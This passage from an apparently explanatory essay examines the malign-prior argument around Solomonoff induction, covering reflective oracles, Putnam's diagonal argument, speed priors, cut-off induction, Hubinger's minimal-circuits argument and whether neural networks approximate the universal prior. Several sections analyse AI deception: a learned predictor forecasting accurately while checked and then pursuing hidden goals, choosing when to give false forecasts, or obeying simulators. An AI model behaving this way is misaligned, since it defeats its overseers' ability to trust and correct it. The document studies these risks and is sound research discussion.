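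The oracle also helps the agents inside other programs. A strong objection to Christiano's argument was that these agents can't compute the prior and so can't work out what its users will do. With the new oracle, they can find the predictor's probabilities to any accuracy they like, though the number of questions they can ask per bit of output is limited. In this respect, the repaired predictor may be easier to manipulate than the original. A commenter on Xu's post had already said that replacing the universal prior with a reflective oracle seems to leave the same problem.

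The construction does give the decision-theoretic reply some of the formal basis it lacked. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a prior based on program length, an agent's own behaviour is always evidence about the rest of its universe, whichever universal machine defines length. This is because a universe needs a shorter program if its agents share code. Suppose two copies of an agent must each choose between helping and betraying the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both help than if they both betray. An embedded agent can help, because its choice is evidence that its copy will do the same. Similarly, its refusal to obey simulators could be evidence that agents like it refuse in general, and so that few simulators would bother with them. The theorem doesn't establish how strong this evidence would be in any particular case.

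Convergence to accurate forecasts doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Meulemans and colleagues point out that experience corrects an agent's beliefs only about actions it takes. An agent convinced that any departure from its usual behaviour would be catastrophic may never depart from it, and so never find out that it was wrong. They show that any fixed pattern of behaviour, however poor, can be the best response to some set of beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts. For agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, they also construct a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent never settles on the best policy, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses. The belief that a simulator will punish disobedience is of this kind, so an embedded predictor that took such a threat seriously could obey forever while correctly forecasting everything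 it observed.

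## Can the prior be computed, and does the strangeness survive limits on running time?

No computer can calculate the universal prior's forecasts exactly, however much time and memory it has. Predicting a real camera's data therefore requires a substitute, and agent hypotheses may do better or worse under the substitute than under the original. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam identified this obstacle in 1963, when he criticised Carnap's attempt to derive probabilities from logic. He required a universal method of induction to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be one that a computer could carry out, and he proved that no method can do both.

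### Putnam's diagonal argument

Sterkenburg's version of the proof takes the construction that defeated the universal predictor and applies it to a computable one. It builds a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/2 or less. A program can do this because the predictor is computable, so the sequence is computable too. But the predictor never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, so its forecasts never converge to the truth.

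Laplace's rule is easy to defeat in this way. Before any data, it gives each bit a probability of 1/2, so we can write 0. It then gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so we write 1. The counts are now equal and the forecast returns to 1/2, so we can write 0 again. The sequence continues 010101… forever. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule only counts 0s and 1s, so it never gives the right bit more than an even chance.

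Adding an alternating program to the predictor's list of hypotheses fixes this failure. But the enlarged predictor is also computable, so the same method produces a new sequence that it fails to predict. The universal predictor avoids this problem only because it is uncomputable, so no program can apply the method to it.

### Forecasts that can only be approximated in the limit

As a computer finds more programs, its estimate of M(x) never decreases. But a forecast is the ratio M(x1) ÷ M(x), and the estimates of both parts grow, so the estimated forecast can rise or fall.

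Suppose the data are six 0s and a computer is searching for programs on a toy machine that print them. It first finds a 3-bit program that prints 0s forever, and estimates a 100% chance of another 0. It then finds a 9-bit program that switches to 1s after six 0s, and the estimate falls to 98.5%. Much later, a 2-bit program that had printed nothing for a trillion steps prints six 0s followed by 1s, and the estimate drops to 33%. No general method can determine whether a silent program will ever print anything, so the computer can't rule out another revision of this size.

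Quantities like this are limit-computable, meaning a computer's estimates converge to the right value but may get worse along the way, as they do for the normalised prior. Sterkenburg, who gives a shorter proof, credits Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter with first proving, in 2015, that no computer can approach the forecasts from below.

No program can compute lower bounds on every forecast that rise towards the true value. If one could, another program could use it to build a sequence that the universal predictor fails to learn. This second program considers runs of 1s of every length and keeps improving the lower bounds on the chance of another 1 after each. One of these bounds must eventually pass 1/2, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and the predictor learns it. The program writes that run followed by a 0, then repeats the process forever. The resulting sequence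 is computable, so the forecasts should converge to its true bits. But just before every 0, the predictor gave a 1 a probability above 1/2, which contradicts that convergence.

Sterkenburg points out that somebody who needs a forecast today has to stop the calculation at some point and use the current estimate. If the rule for stopping is computable, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's diagonal argument applies to it. If the rule isn't computable, nobody can carry out the procedure. More powerful machines don't help. With an oracle that solves the halting problem, one could compute the forecasts, but the diagonal argument would then apply to every predictor that uses the oracle.

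He also asks why anyone who gives up on computability should still want the universal prior. A mixture over all computable probability measures also learns every computable source, and its probabilities for the next symbol always sum to one. Levin's more complicated class of hypotheses was attractive because it seemed to keep the predictor nearly computable, but the universal prior's forecasts are further from computable than the prior itself.

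### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and can't be computed. Defenders usually answer the first objection by appealing to convergence, since each universal prior assigns probability one to its forecasts eventually matching any other's. They answer the second by recommending a computable approximation. Neth argues that these two answers undermine each other.

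By Putnam's argument, every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem no longer covers them. Suppose one approximation keeps only a fair coin and a program that prints 0s forever, while another keeps only a fair coin and a program that prints 010101…. Both then receive an endless run of 0s. The probability that the first gives to all later bits being 0 approaches 1. The second bit refutes the other approximation's alternating program, leaving only the fair coin, which gives probability zero to all later bits being 0. The same evidence therefore drives the two towards the greatest possible disagreement. In general, if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

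Defenders could restore convergence by requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same patterns. But they would then be excluding some computable patterns before seeing any data, and the universal prior was supposed to avoid assumptions of that kind. Defenders could also adopt the exact prior as their real belief and treat the approximation as a calculating aid, but Neth doubts that a person or a machine can hold beliefs that nothing physical could represent or act on.

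The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who calls the prior objective, because the effect of the choice of machine may never disappear from an approximation. It doesn't trouble subjective Bayesians, who already accept that priors express assumptions. It also affects Christiano's argument, because whether a program that contains agents remains in an approximation, and with how much weight, depends on how somebody shortens the list of programs.

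### A prior that charges for time

Solomonoff himself suggested in 1964 that one could restrict the time programs are allowed to take. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which penalises slow programs without excluding them. Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter studied a variant in 2016 with a simple formula:

S(x) = the sum of 2^(-length of p) ÷ (steps p takes to print x), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

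A prior can penalize each program by its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps, so that doubling the running time adds one bit to the penalty. Filan, Leike and Hutter showed that a computer can calculate this prior, although their method takes doubly exponential time.

The formula leads directly to an error bound. If a k-bit program prints the first n bits of the data in t steps, S gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(-k) ÷ t, so

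total log loss on n bits ≤ k + log₂ t

For a 1,000-bit program that takes n² steps to print n bits, the loss over the first billion bits is at most about 1,060 bits. Unlike the universal prior's bound, this one keeps rising as the data grow, but squaring the amount of data, to a billion billion bits, adds only about 60 bits more.

Since the speed prior is computable, Putnam's recipe also produces a sequence that it predicts badly. Its log loss on the first n bits of that sequence is at least n bits, so by the bound, any k-bit program for the sequence takes at least 2^(n-k) steps to output those bits. The speed prior fails only on patterns that take enormous amounts of computation to produce, which may be an acceptable limitation.

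The time penalty for a program that computes a universe grows only with the logarithm of its running time. For example, if a program simulates a universe made of cells, like the Game of Life, by updating one cell at a time, and it makes 2^370 updates, the penalty is 370 bits. Pointing to one particular update also takes 370 bits, so penalizing time roughly doubles the number of bits counted against a location given by coordinates.

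Quantum theory makes the running-time penalty for our own universe much larger. The known general methods for simulating a quantum system exactly on an ordinary computer take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of particles. The penalty is the logarithm of that number, so it grows in proportion to the number of particles, and a grain of sand alone has more than 10^18 atoms. If a camera has recorded a trillion bits, a program that treats each bit as a coin toss has a total penalty of only about a trillion (10^12) bits. An exact simulation of the port would therefore get less weight than the hypothesis that the footage is noise.

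Agents in a simpler universe avoid this penalty if they can predict the footage by approximate methods, as engineers would. The following figures are invented and leave out the noise in the recording, which penalizes every program equally.

| Program | Length | Steps | Cost under the universal prior | Cost under the speed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation of our universe | 1,400 bits | Over 2^(10^18) | 1,400 bits | Over 10^18 bits |
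| Grid universe with agents | 1,400 bits | 2^400 | 1,400 bits | 1,800 bits |
| Model of the port alone | 5,000 bits | 2^60 | 5,000 bits | 5,060 bits |

With these numbers, the speed prior eliminates the direct hypothesis and gives the agents the most weight. If the model of the port needed only 1,500 bits, its total with the running-time penalty would be 1,560, and it would outweigh the agents. A logarithmic penalty therefore doesn't guarantee protection from agents, and it could even eliminate the direct hypothesis that competes with them. To exclude simulated civilisations for certain, the predictor needs a hard limit on running time.

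### Induction over a finite list of programs

*From SLT to AIT* (2025) describes a predictor with hard limits on program length, memory and running time. The predictor treats every string of N bits as a program and weights them all equally, so a k-bit program has weight 2^(-k), as in Rathmanner and Hutter's derivation of the universal prior. The machine halts any program that runs out of time or memory.

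The data consist of inputs with labels, such as photographs marked "ship" or "no ship", and the predictor forecasts only the labels. For every program that fits within the limits,

cut-off predictor's expected total log loss ≤ that program's expected total log loss + that program's length in bits

Suppose a 5,000-bit program loses an average of 0.3 bits per label. Over a million labels it loses 300,000 bits, and the cut-off predictor loses at most 305,000. The bound holds for any choice of inputs, even if the photographs switch from sunny days to fog halfway through. But it only guarantees that the predictor does nearly as well as the best program on the list. If all of those programs do badly in fog, the predictor may do badly too. *From SLT to AIT* points out that people predict many things well with a feasible amount of computation, and leaves the explanation open.

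As with the universal prior, changing the universal machine adds at most the length of a translator to the bound. But the second machine also needs more time and memory to do the same work, so a program that barely stays within the limits on one machine may exceed them on the other.

This predictor is computable, but nobody could run it by brute force, since there are about 10^301 programs to try when N = 1,000. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey what it would take to do something similar quickly. They present a theorem about sequences that a short randomised program generates within a time limit. A fast algorithm can predict these sequences if another fast algorithm can tell strings with a short, quick program from strings with no short program at all.

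Conditioning on the whole history at once could take exponential time even under this assumption. The method therefore supplies the older data as a reference text that the machine's programs can read, and applies Bayes' rule only to a short stretch of recent data. This saves time but needs more data. Suppose the source has a 1,000-bit program and the forecasts should be within 10 percentage points of the truth at 90% of positions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires about 10^14 bits of data, while a predictor with unlimited time would need about a million. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

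The assumption is also probably false. It implies that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, don't exist, but modern encryption relies on them. A short, fast program that contains the key can produce encrypted text that looks like noise without the key. An algorithm that could predict every output of such programs would break the encryption. So if encryption is secure, no efficient predictor can match the cut-off predictor on all such data, though one might still do well on the narrower range of data that people care about.

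For the camera, any realistic time limit excludes both the direct hypothesis and the program that computes a universe with a civilisation in it. The remaining programs are shortcuts, such as a model that combines tides, shipping schedules and the usual appearance of a crane at dusk. None of them contains agents who evolved in another universe, so the argument from evolving civilisations no longer applies, although a shortcut might still have goals of its own.

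### Could a short cut have goals?

Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed about limits on running time. One defended Solomonoff's approach by pointing to cut-off induction, saying that it keeps the main theorems and that finite things are easier to reason about. A critic answered that time limits usually exclude our own universe, because its physics takes an enormous amount of computation. The surviving hypotheses would then be whatever predicts well within the limit, rather than scientific theories in the ordinary sense, and the winner could be a more efficient learning program with a better prior.

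The defender did not object, since the aim was a computable predictor that works well. Most sciences outside particle physics also rely on approximations that are easy to compute. The critic replied that people compare theories by the complexity of the theory itself, not of the approximations used to work out its consequences. The critic added that a predictor should also generalise well and have no goals of its own, and asked why hypotheses that nobody intends as descriptions of reality would have these properties.

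Part of the dispute is about how many bits an inner learning program could save. The defender argued that a general learner running some program is almost never the shortest way to implement that program. The critic answered that a moderately complex world can take more bits to describe than many learners do. Both points can be right. Suppose a good model of the port takes 10,000 bits in the predictor's own programming language, and a 2,000-bit learner uses a language in which the same model takes 7,000. The learner and its version of the model take 9,000 bits together, so they have 2^1000 times the weight of the 10,000-bit model. If the learner's language saved only 1,000 bits, the total would be 11,000, and the 10,000-bit model would have 2^1000 times the weight instead. The learner must also finish its own search within the time limit, which rules out brute force.

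The defender thought the error bound guaranteed good behaviour. The critic disagreed, because a program with goals can predict accurately almost all the time, stay well within the bound, and choose when to make a false forecast. The critic offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound could rule this out. The critic is right on this point, because the bound, like the regret bound for the universal prior, limits only the total loss.

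That doesn't establish that the winning shortcut has goals. An ordinary compression program learns patterns from a file without having goals. The critic needs a reason to expect the best fast learner to pursue goals, and no one in the exchange gives one.

### Are the smallest circuits safe?

A goal-directed program has to spend time on its goals, so strong pressure for speed might remove it. In *Open question*, Christiano made this idea precise by asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", a part that pursues its own goals. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, so the number of gates measures how much computation it does. The obvious argument that the smallest circuit could not contain a daemon is that removing the daemon would leave a smaller circuit that still solves the problem.

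Christiano pointed out that the obvious way to prove this, describing an efficient procedure that turns a circuit with a daemon into a smaller one without it, can't work in general. If the daemon is scrambled thoroughly enough, no efficient procedure can identify what to remove. A proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to construct it.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit that solves a task may be deceptive. He calls a model deceptive if it behaves well in training but fails harmfully elsewhere. Such a model needs extra time to check whether training has ended, so favouring fast models seems to favour honest ones. But for some tasks the fastest solution is to learn. To classify pictures using a supplied set of examples, the smallest circuit may have to train a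 model on those examples and then run it. The fastest way of searching for a model needn't find the fastest model. It might find the simplest one that works, and that model might be deceptive.

His formal argument starts with a collection of tasks and the smallest circuit that reaches a required average score on them. He assumes that this circuit learns a policy for each task, and that the policy is deceptive on at least one of them. He then combines the collection into one large task, in which the environment picks one of the original tasks at random and the circuit has to carry it out. A circuit reaches the required score on the large task exactly when it reaches the required average on the original ones. The same circuit is therefore the smallest for the large task, and it sometimes behaves deceptively there.

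A commenter noticed that the proof uses neither the meaning of "deceptive" nor the assumption that the circuit learns. It would work for any other property, such as outputting a particular number. The converse is trivial, because a single task is a collection of one. So the proof shows that asking about a collection of tasks is equivalent to asking about a single one. Hubinger agreed that the proof generalises, and said he had included the discussion of learning to make the assumptions plausible. His case for deception therefore depends on those assumptions, which the theorem can't support.

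The assumption that fast circuits learn drew the strongest objections. One critic asked why the smallest circuit wouldn't have the finished policy built in, since pressure for speed should remove the search along with the deception. People use machine learning because they can't write down the direct solution, but that solution could still be faster if somebody found it. Hubinger replied that built-in answers take more gates as the number of problems grows, while a learning algorithm does a constant amount of work per problem. For example, it is hard to imagine a lookup table finding the lowest point of every bowl-shaped curve faster than a method that repeatedly steps downhill. The critic accepted that a table would lose when the inputs are unlimited, but still expected a collection of direct shortcuts to beat general search.

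Neither side has shown which is smaller for a realistic task. Even if Hubinger's assumptions hold, penalising computation doesn't prevent deception by itself, because the penalty applies to the circuit, not to the model that the circuit finds. In his example, the circuit does search for a policy that solves the problem, but the model it finds may still be deceptive. He left open the separate problem of extending the safety guarantee to whatever a learner learns.

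The result also transfers poorly to ordinary neural networks. Developers usually fix a network's size before training, and a standard network does the same amount of computation for every input of the same length. Training then adjusts the parameters without rewarding the network for using less computation.

### Do trained networks approximate the universal prior?

Neural networks make good predictions with limited computation, and several researchers have compared them to Solomonoff's predictor. *Proof idea*, an early sketch, proposes that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks is equivalent to induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. The sketch warns readers not to take it too seriously yet.

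*From SLT to AIT* proves something weaker. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts with a uniform prior over some region of a network's possible parameter settings. Choose any good setting, and find the share of the region whose settings give nearly the same forecasts on every possible input. If that share is 2^(-c), then

learner's expected total log loss ≤ the good setting's expected total log loss + tolerance × number of labels + c

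where the tolerance is how far the log-probabilities may differ. The number c plays the part of a program's length, because a good predictor that many settings can produce is easy to find, just as a short program is. If c is 5,000 and the tolerance is 0.001 bits, the learner's extra loss over a million labels is at most 6,000 bits. A smaller tolerance reduces the middle term but usually makes c larger, because fewer settings qualify.

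This bound also holds when the inputs change after training, which is unusual for results about networks. But it describes exact Bayesian updating over all the parameter settings, whereas developers train networks by adjusting one setting step by step. It also doesn't show that networks and programs favour the same predictors. That would take two further results, which *From SLT to AIT* states as conjectures. The first is that cut-off induction over programs does almost as well as any given network. This is probably true in some form, because a computer can simulate the network. The second is that learning on a network does almost as well as any given program. This is probably false for networks in general, because the paper defines them broadly enough to include families of polynomials, which can't imitate a computer. It may hold for recurrent networks, or for language models that write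 out intermediate steps, but proving it for these language models turned out to be harder than expected.

Young raises a different problem with treating large language models as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor, as some papers from 2025 do. The universal prior predicts the continuation of one sequence, while developers train a model on a large collection of separate texts. Joining the texts into one sequence adds information the collection didn't contain. For example, if the texts are joined in alphabetical order, the predictor will learn that order. Young's hierarchical version avoids this by learning which distribution the texts come from, and its average excess error per text falls towards zero as the collection grows. This version describes ideal training with unlimited computation, so researchers can use it as a standard for comparison, but it doesn't show that any real model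 comes close.

Sterkenburg doubts that "approximation" means much here. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine that, within the chosen limits on time and length, runs only the program for that method. The method then counts as an approximation of that machine's universal prior. By this standard, a predictor that always answers 50% qualifies just as a language model does. The approximation also loses the main attraction of the universal prior, its ability to learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to study which assumptions are built into their networks.

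His objection applies to the loose claim that networks resemble the universal prior. It has less force against the two conjectures, which specify the machine, the limits and the permitted excess loss, and so could turn out to be false. Evidence that small networks favour simple functions doesn't settle either conjecture, since a predictor can favour simple functions and still make different predictions from the universal prior in particular cases.

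### A learned predictor with a better prior

Christiano thinks neural networks could share a weakness with the universal prior even if they don't approximate it. In his view, training a network implicitly uses the wrong prior, so the network needs more data than it should and generalises in ways its developers wouldn't endorse. A broad prior can contain a good set of beliefs directly, as a program that expresses them, or indirectly, as a program that works out a better prior and then uses it.

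He expects the indirect route to win in many cases because choosing a program at random is a poor way to form beliefs. An intelligent reasoner who knew nothing about its world could still do better, for instance by ignoring hypotheses under which it wouldn't exist or its choices wouldn't matter. In the malign prior argument, a civilisation in another universe makes this improvement, whereas in a network, a learned part would have to make it without simulating anything so large.

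Christiano has two concerns about such a part. First, it might predict well where people can check its answers but generalise badly to the questions they most care about. AI systems with simple goals might never need to answer those questions, which would give them an advantage over systems that try to do what people want. The second concern is closer to the malign prior. Many different goals give a reason to predict accurately while somebody is checking, so the simplest good predictor might have a goal unrelated to prediction and pursue it once the checks stop.

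The theorems about universal priors don't prove this for networks. Christiano doesn't estimate how many bits the better prior would save in a network, and a network can't represent every program, so it may not be able to represent the agents with the shortest descriptions. The argument also assumes that good reasoning about priors tends to come with goals, the same unsupported step as in the dispute over short cuts. Christiano calls the problem a huge obstacle in theory and says it is unclear how serious it will be in practice, though he thinks there is a reasonable chance that it will matter.

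Christiano's preferred remedy is to improve the outer system's prior until no inner agent can predictably do better. No network will ever use exactly the prior that people would endorse on reflection, because its computation is limited, so he asks only that its prior be as good as those limits allow. If part of a network learned a better prior, that would show the network could have used a better one from the start.
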